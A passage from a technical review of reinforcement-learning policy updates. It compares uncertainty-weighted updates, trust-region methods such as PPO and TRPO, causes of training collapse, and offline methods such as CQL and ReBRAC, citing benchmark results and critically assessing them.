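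Oren and colleagues then put the update into Gumbel AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself and searching through possible moves. Counts are meaningful again here because each search returns to the same positions many times. They set the error variance for each move in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of times the search has tried that move. In 9 × 9 Go, the new version was on average 108 rating points stronger than the original, a win rate of about 65%. Adding a network output that predicts a value for each move raised the lead to 277 points, a win rate of about 83%.

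The third test used ReBRAC, which learns robot control from fixed datasets by maximising estimated values while imitating the recorded actions. These are the average scores from 20 runs, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert:

| Simulated robot | ReBRAC | With the weighted update |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 49.7 | 50.9 |
| Hopper | 88.2 | 87.0 |
| Walker2d | 78.8 | 84.7 |
| Ant | 17.1 | 40.2 |

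About 80% of the total gain comes from Ant. That gain may not be due to the uncertainty weight, because the new version also doubles the strength of the value term relative to imitation. Oren and colleagues did not retune the original method, so the comparison does not separate the two effects. The weighted update also improved the average score of Soft Actor-Critic, a common method for continuous control, on ten simulated tasks.

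### How reliable are learned uncertainty estimates?

For the ReBRAC and Soft Actor-Critic tests, Oren and colleagues estimated the variance as half the squared difference between two value networks' advantage estimates, a method they describe as rudimentary. Both algorithms already train two value networks, so this requires no extra ones.

Two networks are too few to estimate the variance reliably, even if their errors were independent and normally distributed. The estimated variance would be less than a tenth of the true variance about 25% of the time, compared with about 2% for five networks. When the true σ equals τ, the correct weight is 0.5, but an estimate ten times too small gives a weight of 0.91.

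More networks would not help if they all share an error, as CAL's cost networks can. Five networks trained on the misled robot's 100 runs would all learn from the same single attempt at the ramp, which succeeded. They may all estimate its value near 1, with almost no disagreement. The weight is then close to 1, and the update raises the ramp's probability to about 45%, as it would without any correction. Disagreement can reveal a lack of data only if the networks' predictions differ where data are scarce, and ordinary training does not ensure this.

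Search counts have a related flaw. A program tries a move more often if its early results look good, so the most-visited moves tend to be overestimated, and this bias does not shrink in proportion to 1/N. Oren and colleagues recognise the problem and give the counts less weight when they train the network that predicts move values, but their update still assumes that the variance is proportional to 1/N.

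They checked their assumptions about errors on 8,192 Go positions by comparing the network's prediction for each move with its evaluation of the next position. The discrepancies varied more for moves that typically get less search, as expected, and most followed a roughly normal distribution. But large discrepancies were more common than a normal distribution predicts, and these are the errors most likely to cause a serious mistake. The check also compares the network with itself, so it cannot detect a misjudgement that affects both positions.

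In another maze test, Oren and colleagues biased the estimates by updating them only one step at a time. The agent still knew the variance of the added noise, but that variance no longer accounted for all of the error. The weighted update still performed best, but its lead was smaller and no longer grew with the noise.

DeepSPI's prediction errors have the opposite weakness, because they can be large even when the model is correct. If an action leads at random to one of two very different states, even a perfect model will often predict the wrong one. The transition error then penalises the action for being unpredictable, however much data the agent has. However, a badly wrong model barely raises the average error if its mistakes are in a part of the game that the old policy rarely visits. Delgrange and colleagues illustrate this with a model that assigns a reward of 20 to a rarely visited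 region whose true rewards are negative.

Even a correct uncertainty estimate may not stop bad updates. In Soft Actor-Critic, the weight changes how strongly each sampled action influences the network. Oren and colleagues acknowledge that, for a single action in a fixed state, the weight doesn't change which action maximises the estimated value. Repeated updates can therefore still move towards an overestimated action, only more slowly. The delay helps if the agent collects new data that can correct the estimate in the meantime, but a fixed dataset provides no new data.

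## When do trust-region methods collapse in practice?

TRPO and PPO usually take much larger steps than the guarantee of improvement allows. With a discount factor of 0.99, Sandhu and Parr calculate that the guarantee for conservative policy iteration requires a total variation distance below 0.25% in every state. They compare this limit with the average KL divergence in real training runs, about 0.05, and call that at least 20 times too large. The factor of 20 seems to come from dividing 0.05 by 0.0025, which compares a KL divergence with a total variation distance. The gap is wider when both are measured as total variation distances. Simulated robots usually draw their actions from a normal distribution, and shifting that distribution by a KL divergence of 0.05 gives a total variation distance of 12.6%, about 50 times the limit.

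The theorem doesn't cover such large steps, but they still improve the policy in most runs. Their size alone therefore can't explain why some runs collapse.

### Clipping does not keep ratios in range

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the size of policy updates as agents learned to control a simulated humanoid. They had tuned TRPO's KL limit for each task, and the best values were 0.07 for the humanoid, 0.04 for a two-legged walker and 0.13 for a one-legged hopper, compared with 0.01 in the original TRPO experiments. TRPO kept the average divergence within its limit. PPO's average divergence was also low relative to that limit, but its largest probability ratios consistently exceeded the upper clipping limit of 1.2.

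If one large step raises the probability ratio of an action with positive estimated advantage from 1 to 4, the clipped objective is flat there, so this sample provides no gradient to move the ratio back towards the clipping limit of 1.2.

*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that clipping has the same gradient as a KL term with a separate coefficient for each sample, and describes clipping as a KL penalty for this reason. The coefficient is zero inside the clipping range. For a sample that has overshot the range, it exactly cancels the advantage, whether the ratio is 1.3 or 4, so the sample's gradient vanishes and does not pull the new policy back toward the old one. The coefficient is also negative when the advantage is positive, whereas an ordinary penalty always has a positive coefficient.

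After clipping removes a sample's gradient, other samples continue to change the network. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* proves that a small step pushes the clipped sample's ratio further outside the clipping range whenever the gradient of the whole batch points the same way as the removed gradient. In a million samples from benchmark tasks, this condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. Ratios above 4 occurred on almost every task.

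A sampled action's probability ratio can stay within the clipping range while the probabilities of other actions in the same state change substantially. In a large problem, a batch usually contains only one action from each state, and *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that clipping leaves the unsampled actions unconstrained. Suppose three actions have old probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the agent samples only the first. If the new probabilities are 0.4, 0.0001 and 0.5999, the sampled ratio is exactly 1, but KL(old‖new) is 3.1.

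Many PPO implementations measure the KL divergence during the update and stop early if it grows too large, as *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) notes. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* instead uses the KL divergence to detect when the policy is outside the trust region, and then reverses the gradient. This improved final performance and learning speed on several benchmarks.

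### How much does the clip contribute?

PPO's standard code contains many features besides clipping, such as reward scaling, a falling learning rate and a particular way of initialising the networks. Engstrom and colleagues tested PPO and TRPO with and without these extras, training at least 80 agents for each result. The table shows average final returns:

| Method | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
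|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with extras, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO with extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without extras | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The extras usually mattered more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the choice had no significant effect on any task when the extras were held fixed. Their humanoid results contradict this, since TRPO with extras beat PPO with extras by 224 points, far more than the uncertainty in either average.

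The extras also changed the size of the steps. On the humanoid task, with the same clipping rule, PPO's average KL divergence rose throughout training without the extras, but peaked halfway through and then fell when they were included.

PPO without clipping did about as well as ordinary PPO on the humanoid and somewhat worse on the hopper and walker. But its best learning rate was lower than ordinary PPO's, by a factor of 5 on the hopper, 5.5 on the walker and 7.5 on the humanoid. The lower learning rates probably provided some of the limit on policy changes that clipping normally provides. These results are average returns, so they don't show how often individual runs collapsed.

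Replacing the clip with a single KL penalty can greatly reduce returns. Colletti and Holzinger trained agents for a million steps with five random seeds. On a four-legged robot called Ant, clipping reached an average return of 2,193, compared with 16 for a fixed KL(old‖new) penalty and 159 for one that adapts during training. The penalties also did worse than clipping on the humanoid, but they matched it on the hopper, the walker and a running robot called HalfCheetah.

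The proposed explanation for the failure on Ant is that a penalty coefficient large enough to restrain a few runaway samples also restrains all the others. This is plausible but untested. The penalty settings were chosen on three easier tasks, so poor tuning for Ant could also explain the failure.

### Better value estimates instead of a trust region

*Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhang and Gao, 2025) argues that accurate value estimates matter more than a trust region. They tested the plain policy gradient, which has no clip, KL limit or probability ratio. After each batch of 2,048 environment steps, they updated the policy once and the value network between one and 100 times. By default, PPO makes ten passes over the batch in minibatches of 64, updating each network 320 times.

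The plain method did badly with one value step, but with 50 or more it matched PPO on Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah and beat it on Ant and Humanoid. The gap between predicted and actual returns shrank as value steps increased. PPO's performance fell after two million steps on Walker and Ant, while the plain method kept improving.

The next table shows returns averaged over five seeds. The plain method uses 100 value steps. In the noisier setting, the advantage estimates use complete sampled returns, which vary more.

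| Method | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 2,602 | 3,458 | 4,929 |
| PPO | 1,965 | 2,528 | 4,489 |
| Plain policy gradient, noisier advantages | 2,323 | 3,124 | 4,381 |
| PPO, noisier advantages | 1,611 | 1,432 | 2,604 |

The noise reduced the plain method's return by about 10% on each task, but it reduced PPO's return by more than 40% on the walker and HalfCheetah.

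Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why the value network needs more steps than the policy. In many robot tasks, small differences in movement grow exponentially over time, so a tiny change to the policy can change the return a lot. They estimate that the change in return is proportional to the parameter change raised to a power that can be below 1. If the power is 0.5, a parameter change 100 times smaller makes the change in return only 10 times smaller. A value network's output can change only in direct proportion to the change in its own parameters, so it needs several steps to catch up. But the argument relies on an upper limit on how fast the return can change, and doesn't show that it usually changes that fast.

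The experiment doesn't show that agents can do without limits on the policy, because a single gradient step per batch is itself a small update. On the hopper, Wang and colleagues found that it kept all the ratios within PPO's clipping range, while PPO with ten passes did not. PPO with one pass also stayed in range but performed worse than with ten, perhaps because its value network also took fewer steps.

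Another of their results is better explained by a limit on policy steps than by the emphasis on value steps. On Ant and the humanoid, PPO improved substantially when it made two passes over the batch in groups of 512, which cut the steps from 320 to eight for both the policy and the value network. PPO also ran without reward scaling or a falling learning rate, two of the extras that Engstrom and colleagues had found important, so the comparison understates what PPO can do with them. Wang and colleagues limit their conclusions to continuous control and do not extend them to language models.

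### Noisy estimates and poor anchors

Lazić and colleagues analysed a two-armed bandit in which noise kept TRPO from ever settling on the better arm. They also looked for this weakness of a hard KL limit in larger problems.

Lazić and colleagues compared four ways of updating a policy on a task where the agent earned a reward for correctly naming handwritten digits in images. One used a KL limit, one used a direct KL penalty, and two used objectives that approximate the penalised update but are easier to optimise because they have no false optima as functions of the policy network's outputs. The agent learned much faster with these two objectives than with the limit or the direct penalty, so on this task the shape of the objective mattered more than whether the KL divergence was limited or penalised.

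On three control tasks, the results were closer to the bandit's. When balancing a pole with a simple log-linear policy, the version with the limit oscillated more than the penalised versions, though all came close to the best possible return. It tended to perform better with a neural network. On the pole swing-up and ball-in-cup tasks, it found good policies but learned more slowly and oscillated more near the optimum. These tasks also require exploration, so the cause is harder to isolate. The runs show instability around a good policy, which is milder than a lasting collapse.

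Once a policy has become worse, a trust region can also slow its recovery, because the next update must stay close to the bad policy. To address this, Le, George and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Constrain Policy Optimization with Virtual Trust Region*, penalise distance from both the old policy and a "virtual" policy, with more weight on whichever has the higher estimated return. The agent stores up to 40 past policies, and a small network learns how to average them into the virtual policy.

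On Pendulum, a simple balancing task, this method had an average return of −133 with a memory of five policies, compared with −591 for PPO and −464 for a fixed KL penalty, both at their best settings. The differences were small on a lunar lander and a two-legged walker. Three other methods with a single anchor had returns between −136 and −148 on Pendulum, so the result there is weak evidence that a bad anchor caused the low returns of PPO and the fixed KL penalty.

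### Collapse late in training

Some PPO agents learn well for millions of steps and then lose almost all their performance. Moalla and colleagues studied this on six Atari games and four simulated robots, using standard PPO settings but a constant learning rate. Performance collapsed in three of the games and on three of the robots.

They tracked the outputs of the policy network's last hidden layer, called its features. The feature rank, which is the number of independent combinations needed to reproduce 99% of the variation in these outputs, declined in five of the six games and in seven of eight robot settings (four robots, each with two types of neuron). In runs that collapsed, most neurons ended up giving the same output in every state. The policy then chose among its actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every state.

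The collapsed agents did not recover. Moalla and colleagues trained copies of the networks from different stages of training to fit a new function. Later copies fit it less well, and the error rose sharply around the collapse. This loss of plasticity, or reduced ability to learn, also appeared during the original training, where PPO's objective improved less and less with each batch.

The policy collapsed sooner with more passes over each batch, and in a longer test it eventually collapsed at every setting. A bad value network did not seem to be the cause, because in most tasks its features deteriorated only after the policy's performance had fallen. Gravitar, a game with rare rewards, was an exception.

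Clipping cannot prevent this because it treats each state separately. Suppose only one neuron still responds to the state, with an output of 1 in state x and 2 in state y. The same action looks good in both states and starts with a probability of 50%, so a clip range of 0.2 should stop the increase at 60%. The probability reaches 60% in y when it is only 55% in x. Samples from x then continue to increase the shared weight until the probability in x also reaches 60%. By then, the probability in y is 69%, a ratio of 1.38 to its starting value. In a healthy network, updates for different states interfere much less.

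The measurements fit this account. Around the collapse, among actions whose probability ratios were below the clipping range, the average ratio fell far below the range's lower limit. Moalla and colleagues found no significant link between feature rank and the size of the violations while the features were still rich.

They tested several remedies:

- **Limiting the change in features.** Proximal Feature Optimization penalises the squared change in the inputs to the last hidden layer's neurons. In Phoenix and NameThisGame, two of the games with the clearest collapses, no run collapsed any more.
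- **Sharing layers between the policy and value networks.** This helped in the same two games but made Gravitar worse. When the experimenters hid 90% of the rewards in Phoenix, sharing became harmful there too.
- **Resetting or shortening the optimiser's memory.** Adam adjusts each step using averages of earlier gradients. Discarding them after each batch, or letting them fade sooner, improved the features in the Atari games but did not reliably prevent collapse.

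The first remedy is a kind of trust region, applied to the network's internal features instead of its action probabilities. Its success is good evidence that deteriorating features contribute to these collapses. But the networks were fairly small and had no normalisation layers or weight decay, both of which can change how features evolve.

### Hold the target policy, move the data

In a small maze called Four Rooms, Sandhu and Parr could compare PPO's value network with the exact values, and they saw a different kind of collapse. Around update 50, the network began to overestimate the values of states along the left wall. By update 60, the policy had learned to avoid the bottom room, so the agent collected too little data there to correct the estimates. Between updates 80 and 90, its behaviour in that room became much worse. The return later recovered, but only because the agent had learned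 to avoid that room, which is not the best policy.

Their alternative, Stable Value PPO, separates the policy that the agent evaluates from the policy that collects data:

1. Freeze a target policy, and start the data-collecting policy as a copy of it.
2. Collect data, and train the value network to predict the target policy's returns. Probability ratios correct for the difference between the two policies.
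3. Improve the data-collecting policy with PPO's usual clipped update.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the value estimates stop changing much, or until a maximum number of rounds. Then make the data-collecting policy the new target.

The target policy can move a long way in one jump because it adopts many small changes at once. By then, the agent has already been collecting data near where the new target will go. The penalty for a shift in state visits in the two-term bound therefore depends only on the last small change to the data-collecting policy. The guarantee requires this change to be small in every state and the value error to be low. The algorithm can measure neither directly, so it uses the stability of the value estimates as a proxy. The maximum number of rounds can force a jump even if the estimates are unstable.

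In Four Rooms, the method kept its first target for 30 rounds and eventually found the best policy. The states it visited shifted about as much from round to round as they did under PPO, so a smaller shift doesn't explain the difference. The two differed mainly in their value error on the states the next policy visited, and this error spiked sharply under PPO.

Sandhu and Parr then tested two versions, one that waits for stable value estimates and one that updates the target at fixed intervals. They ran both on 16 Atari games with five seeds each, and on 12 simulated control tasks with 12 seeds.

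| Version and tasks | Median return (PPO = 100) | Geometric mean return | Average target step (PPO = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for stability, Atari | 105 | 113 | 2.0 |
| Every nine rounds, Atari | 104 | 133 | 6.1 |
| Waits for stability, control | 100 | 103 | 1.1 |
| Every eight rounds, control | 97 | 93 | 14.9 |

The version that waits for stability had a higher average return than PPO in 11 of the 16 games. The difference was significant at the 10% level in six, and no game was significantly worse. The fixed version was significantly better in seven. Its high mean comes largely from Asterix, where it scored almost eight times as much as PPO, while in Bowling it scored 30% less. The results show that large target steps need not cause collapse in Atari games, although the data-collecting policy still changed in small steps.

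The control tasks provide less support. The version that waits for stability updated its target in about 97% of rounds, so it was almost ordinary PPO. The fixed version took much larger steps, but its return was 27% below PPO's on the walker and 22% below on an object-pushing task. Sandhu and Parr suspect that the corrections for the difference between the two policies are too noisy when actions are continuous.

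Phoenix and NameThisGame, where Moalla and colleagues saw PPO collapse, were among the games with the largest gains, between 37% and 86%. Better value estimates might therefore protect against feature collapse as well. But Sandhu and Parr used larger networks with normalisation layers and a falling learning rate, and tracked value estimates and policy changes but did not track features.

### Measured and conjectured causes

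Limiting how much the policy learns from one batch is the best-supported way to avoid collapse. In Moalla and colleagues' experiments, more passes over the same data made collapse happen earlier, and fewer policy steps improved PPO on Ant and the humanoid. A KL constraint, a low learning rate or a single gradient step can impose this limit, but clipping alone does not guarantee it. In long runs, limiting each update is not enough, because the network's features can deteriorate over many small updates. Penalising changes in the features prevented collapse in two games, which supports feature deterioration as a cause.

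A third condition for avoiding collapse is accurate value estimates in the states that the next policy will visit. The direct evidence comes from one small maze, the only case here where the estimates could be compared with exact values. In the robot tasks, extra training steps for the value function reduced its error and raised the return, but the experiments did not test whether these steps prevent collapse. The Atari gains of Stable Value PPO are consistent with a need for accurate values but do not establish it.

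Ratios outside the clipping range are a less certain cause of collapse, because they are common in successful runs. Moalla and colleagues argue that poor features and a broken trust region make each other worse. Their two-state example shows only that poor features make clipping ineffective. No experiment has yet isolated the reverse effect, in which a broken trust region makes the features worse. The same is true of two other proposed mechanisms, that a bad old policy keeps later policies from recovering and that the oscillation seen in bandits grows into a lasting collapse in large networks.

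## What do direct comparisons on the same tasks show?

Very few experiments compare an error-aware update with a trust-region update on the same data. Sarafian and colleagues made the most direct comparisons, testing RBI on a two-armed bandit and then on Atari games. More studies use fixed datasets to compare policy constraints with methods that lower the estimated values of unfamiliar actions.

### One update on a two-armed bandit

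In the bandit, one arm pays −1 on average and the other pays +1, both with normally distributed noise. The old policy pulls the arms for one batch, and the agent then updates once. Sarafian and colleagues calculated the average return after a greedy update and after RBI's reroute update, for several batch sizes and noise levels. The greedy update did better when the old policy preferred the worse arm. When the old policy was already good, the greedy update could lower the average return, while RBI always raised it.

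A short calculation explains both results. Let p be the old policy's probability of pulling the better arm, and P the probability that the batch ranks the arms correctly. The old policy's return is 2p − 1 and the greedy policy's average return is 2P − 1, so the greedy update helps on average only if P is larger than p. A reroute update with limits of 0.5 and 1.5 shifts the same amount of probability whichever arm looks better, so it helps on average whenever P is above 50%, which is always true here because the noise is symmetric.

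Here are the results for a batch of 20 pulls, divided between the arms in proportion to the old policy, with a standard deviation of 3:

| Old probability of the better arm | Chance of a correct ranking | Old return | Greedy, average | Reroute, average | Greedy, if misled | Reroute, if misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | −0.80 | 0.63 | −0.74 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| 50% | 93% | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.43 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
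| 90% | 81% | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.86 | −1.00 | 0.70 |

In the last row, the reroute update still makes the policy worse in 19% of batches, but the loss is only 0.1, compared with 1.8 for the greedy update. Sarafian and colleagues call the RBI step safe because its average return is higher than the old policy's. This is a weaker property than safe policy improvement, which limits the probability of a loss.

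This test also does not show that RBI is better than other cautious updates, because a total variation limit of 0.05 would give exactly the same results in the last row.

### Which updates commit too early?

In a second bandit test, the agent kept pulling arms and updating its policy. It made its first ten pulls and 10% of later pulls at random, and its policy gave every arm a probability of at least 0.1%. Sarafian and colleagues compared five updates: a reroute constraint with limits of 0.5 and 1.5, a total variation limit of 0.25, a KL(new‖old) penalty with a temperature of 1, a greedy update, and an exact maximiser of PPO's objective with a clip range of 0.5. With two arms, this PPO maximiser is also greedy.

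When the better arm was less noisy, every method found it quickly, though RBI was slightly slower than the rest. When the better arm was noisier, RBI learned fastest at first, followed by the KL penalty. A few unlucky pulls can make a noisy arm look bad, and an agent that then commits to the other arm rarely pulls the noisy one again, so it corrects the mistake slowly. RBI commits more slowly and keeps collecting evidence on both arms.

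The lead also depended on how the agent estimated values. It faded when the estimate was the average of all past rewards, because the errors eventually averaged out, but it persisted when each new reward had a fixed weight of 1%, because older rewards then counted for less and less. Sarafian and colleagues expect the second case to be more typical of larger problems, where the policy keeps changing and old returns go out of date.

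But the updates were not equally fast. Ignoring random exploration, a total variation limit of 0.25 lets an arm's probability fall from 50% to the 0.1% floor in two updates, while reroute's lower limit of 0.5 requires nine. A total variation limit of 0.06 would also require nine, but nobody tested it. The result therefore supports committing slowly when rewards are noisy, but is little evidence on whether the limit should depend on an action's old probability. Sarafian and colleagues describe RBI as similar in practice to the KL penalty, but prefer it because its two limits do not need rescaling when the rewards change.

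### Learning Atari from human play

The Atari test on human play comes closer to the problem for which Sarafian and colleagues derived RBI, since it makes a single update from fixed data. They used about 1,000 recorded episodes for each of four games. For each game, they applied different updates to the same two networks, the model of the average player and the return predictor. These are the final scores:

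| Method | Ms. Pac-Man | Qbert | Montezuma's Revenge | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players, average | 3,024 | 3,401 | 1,436 | 634 |
| Cloned average player | 1,519 | 8,562 | 1,761 | 678 |
| Reroute, 0.5 to 1.5 | 1,550 | 12,123 | 2,379 | 709 |
| Reroute, 0.25 to 1.75 | 1,638 | 13,254 | 2,431 | 682 |
| Reroute, 0 to 2 | 1,565 | 14,494 | 473 | 675 |
| Total variation, 0.25 | 1,352 | 5,089 | 390 | 573 |
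| PPO, clip range 0.5 | 1,528 | 14,089 | 388 | 547 |
| DQfD | 83 | 1,404 | 1,315 | 402 |

DQfD is a form of deep Q-learning that starts from demonstrations but is only loosely constrained by them. The old policy here is the cloned player, which scored far higher than the average human in Qbert, probably because good episodes last longer and so supply more of the training data.

Reroute limits of 0.5 and 1.5 improved on the cloned player's score in all four games, by 42% in Qbert and 35% in Montezuma's Revenge, but by only 5% in Space Invaders and 2% in Ms. Pac-Man. The total variation limit did worse than the cloned player in every game. PPO scored higher than these reroute limits in Qbert, but it scored 78% lower than the cloned player in Montezuma's Revenge.

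Sarafian and colleagues attribute the falls in Montezuma's Revenge to actions whose probability dropped to zero. The player needs long sequences of correct moves to earn any reward, so removing one necessary move can cut off everything that follows. The scores fit this explanation, since limits of 0.25 and 1.75 gave the highest score, while limits of 0 and 2 gave a score almost as low as PPO's. PPO's maximisers, like a reroute update with c_min = 0, can drop actions entirely. However, the two reroute versions also differ in their upper limits, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of c_min.

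The tightest limits, 0.5 and 1.5, were not clearly the best. Sarafian and colleagues say they gave the best overall performance, but limits of 0.25 and 1.75 scored higher in three of the four games and also beat the cloned player in all four.

The looser reroute versions provide a better test against total variation than the tightest ones, whose limits are stricter than the total variation limit of 0.25. With reroute limits of 0 and 2, the new policy can be up to 0.5 away from the old one in total variation, twice as far as the total variation limit allows, and it still scored higher in all four games. This result is the experiment's best evidence that the shape of a limit matters as well as its size. The two rules differ most for actions that players almost never took, whose probability the total variation update can raise by 25 percentage points and the reroute update can at most double.

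Sarafian and colleagues report these scores without error bars or the number of runs, so the small differences in Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders may be noise. In the recordings, rewards and actions were about two frames out of step with the images, and the simulator used for recording behaved differently from the one used for testing. After correcting the delays, the experimenters chose a further timing offset for each game based on the score it produced, so every method's results reflect some tuning on the test games.

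The PPO row shows PPO's clipped objective applied once to fixed human data, with a clip range of 0.5. Ordinary PPO usually has a clip range of 0.2 and can correct its mistakes with new data after each small update. The score of 388 is therefore evidence against using the clipped objective to learn from recordings, but only weak evidence about how often ordinary PPO collapses.

### Twelve games without human data

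Sarafian and colleagues also trained RBI from scratch on 12 Atari games, with limits of 0.1 and 2. They compared it with two value-based agents, using their own version of Ape-X and the published scores of Rainbow. In Ape-X, many actors collect data for one value network and act almost greedily on its estimates. RBI and Ape-X each trained for 3.125 million updates, and all three agents processed the same number of states.

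RBI, Ape-X and Rainbow tied in Freeway. In the other 11 games, RBI beat Ape-X in seven and Rainbow in nine. RBI scored more than twice as much as Ape-X in Seaquest (26,964 against 12,921), but less than a third as much in Berzerk (12,159 against 43,868). RBI led for most of the training in Berzerk, until Ape-X found a better strategy near the end. Other differences were tiny, such as 40.4 against 39.9 in Ice Hockey.

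The test compares RBI only with nearly greedy updates, not with any trust-region method. RBI also differs from those updates in more than the reroute constraint. It has a separate policy network, and Sarafian and colleagues report a significant improvement from giving more weight to states where the choice of action matters most. Testing RBI without the reroute limits would have shown how much they contribute. DeepSPI's Atari results do include PPO, but DeepSPI adds a world model as well as ratio limits.

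### When a pretrained policy starts learning online

Wexler, Sarafian and Kraus (2022), in *Analyzing and Overcoming Degradation in Warm-Start Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much performance an agent loses when it starts training from a good policy. They trained a policy for each of four simulated robots to a set performance level with TD3, an algorithm that adjusts the policy to maximise a learned value function. They then copied the policy, but not the value network, into a new agent, which collected 50,000 steps of data to train a new value network before changing the policy.

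In most runs, the return fell sharply as soon as policy updates began. Recovery took roughly 500,000 steps, about half as many as learning from scratch.

The new value network did not distinguish the policy's own actions from others. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, Wexler and colleagues compared the estimated value of the policy's action with the values of randomly altered actions in the same state. The policy was already good, but its action ranked at the 52nd percentile on average, about what chance would give. The original value network, whose training data included many bad actions, ranked it at the 95th. Updating the policy with the new network therefore pushed it towards untried actions. These led to unfamiliar states, where the network's estimates could not guide the policy back to familiar ones.

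Starting with the original value network or its training data made the fall smaller. PPO and two other methods that learn only from fresh data did not show the same fall, but warm-started PPO ended with lower returns than the methods that reuse old data. Learning from fresh data is a more likely explanation for PPO's smaller fall than clipping, because one of the other two methods was the plain policy gradient, which has no clipping or trust region.

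Wexler and colleagues propose an error-aware alternative, Confidence Constrained Learning (CCL). It combines the usual update with imitation of the pretrained policy, and reduces the weight on imitation as the policy's actions rise in the value network's ranking. These are the returns on HalfCheetah during training:

| Starting return | Method | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | TD3 | −589 | 7,180 | 9,626 |
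| About 4,000 | CCL | 2,690 | 6,194 | 8,521 |
| About 10,000 | TD3 | −1,084 | 8,865 | 11,381 |
| About 10,000 | CCL | 7,393 | 10,169 | 10,875 |

CCL prevented most of the fall in both cases. With the weaker starting policy, this reduced the average return by about 1,000. With the stronger one, CCL also had the higher average return, because TD3 took so long to recover.

The initial weights on the value estimates in the two CCL results differ by a factor of 100, and a user would have to choose this weight before seeing how far the return falls. A fixed imitation penalty sometimes offered an equally good compromise between the lowest and highest returns. A lower learning rate also reduced the fall but slowed learning. The confidence measure also comes from the same network whose errors cause the problem. If that network wrongly ranked the policy's actions highly, the constraint would relax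 too soon.

### Constrain the policy or lower the values?

An agent learning from a fixed dataset cannot recover from mistakes by trying its new actions. As in the tabular case, methods either constrain the policy or lower the values of unfamiliar actions. The constraint here is a penalty on actions that differ from the recorded ones.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the best-known pessimistic method, CQL. Its training objective lowers the values of actions that the new policy favours and raises those of actions in the data. If the agent keeps a separate value for every action, each round sets

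q(s, a) = target(s, a) − w · (π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1),

where the target is the usual estimate, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and w is the strength of the penalty. The average penalty over the new policy's actions is w · (Σ π²/β − 1), which is exactly w times the chi-squared divergence. So although CQL changes only the values, it penalises the same quantity that the reroute constraint keeps small.

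The delivery robot's estimates in the yard are 1 for the ramp and 0.8 for the path. With w = 0.1, the policy with the highest penalised value raises the ramp's probability only from 10% to 19%. Kumar and colleagues prove that if w is large enough to outweigh the sampling error, then with high probability the new policy's estimated value does not exceed its true value in any recorded state. The basic proof assumes a table of values, and they extend it to some kinds of function approximation.

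The penalty also affects earlier decisions, because lowering a state's value lowers the value of actions that lead to it. *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls constraints without this effect "myopic", because they act only on the choice in the current state, and it includes TD3+BC in this group. TD3+BC is a simple method that adds an imitation penalty to TD3's policy update.

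*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) combines several constraints in one program, BRAC, to vary one component at a time. It tests them on four simulated robots with five datasets each. No distance measure was consistently best. KL(new‖old), the Wasserstein distance and a kernel-based measure called MMD gave similar returns, all well above the old policy's. A fixed penalty weight did slightly better than one that adapted to meet a distance limit. Adding the penalty to the value estimates as well as the policy update usually brought a small further gain.

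This seems to conflict with the Atari result, where the shape of the limit made a large difference. Wu and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which is that even when several noisy policies collect the data, the noise may add more variety to the states than to the actions within one state. They expect the choice of distance to matter more in bandits and in problems with few states.

### How old rankings changed

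In 2020, Kumar and colleagues reported that CQL often achieved two to five times the return of earlier methods. By 2023, policy constraints had overtaken it on D4RL, a standard collection of fixed datasets. Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced ReBRAC, which extends TD3+BC with a second imitation penalty on the values and several changes to the networks and training. The table gives their average scores, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert:

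| Method | How it avoids unfamiliar actions | Moving robots | Maze navigation | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | Imitation penalty on the policy | 70.3 | 28.7 | 49.9 |
| CQL | Pessimistic values | 73.6 | 50.6 | 40.3 |
| IQL | Learns values only from recorded actions | 72.9 | 58.3 | 53.4 |
| SAC-RND | Novelty penalty on policy and values | 82.6 | 60.9 | 12.9 |
| ReBRAC | Imitation penalty on policy and values | 81.2 | 76.8 | 58.6 |

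Tarasov and colleagues tuned TD3+BC and IQL themselves but copied CQL's scores from earlier papers, so part of ReBRAC's lead over CQL may come from tuning. SAC-RND is the most error-aware method in the table because it penalises actions that a separate network scores as unfamiliar. It had the best average on the moving-robot tasks but by far the worst on the robot-hand tasks, where even plain imitation scored 36.7.

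When ReBRAC was tested with one component removed at a time, the full method averaged 72.2 overall. The average fell to 11.4 without the penalty on the policy, but only to 71.5 without the penalty on the values. Removing layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the value network on a similar scale, cut it to 38.0. The policy penalty was therefore essential, but layer normalisation, which has nothing to do with the distance between policies, mattered much more than the value penalty. Similarly, in the warm-start study, an imitation penalty on the policy greatly reduced the initial fall in return, while a penalty on the values alone did not reduce it at any strength tested.

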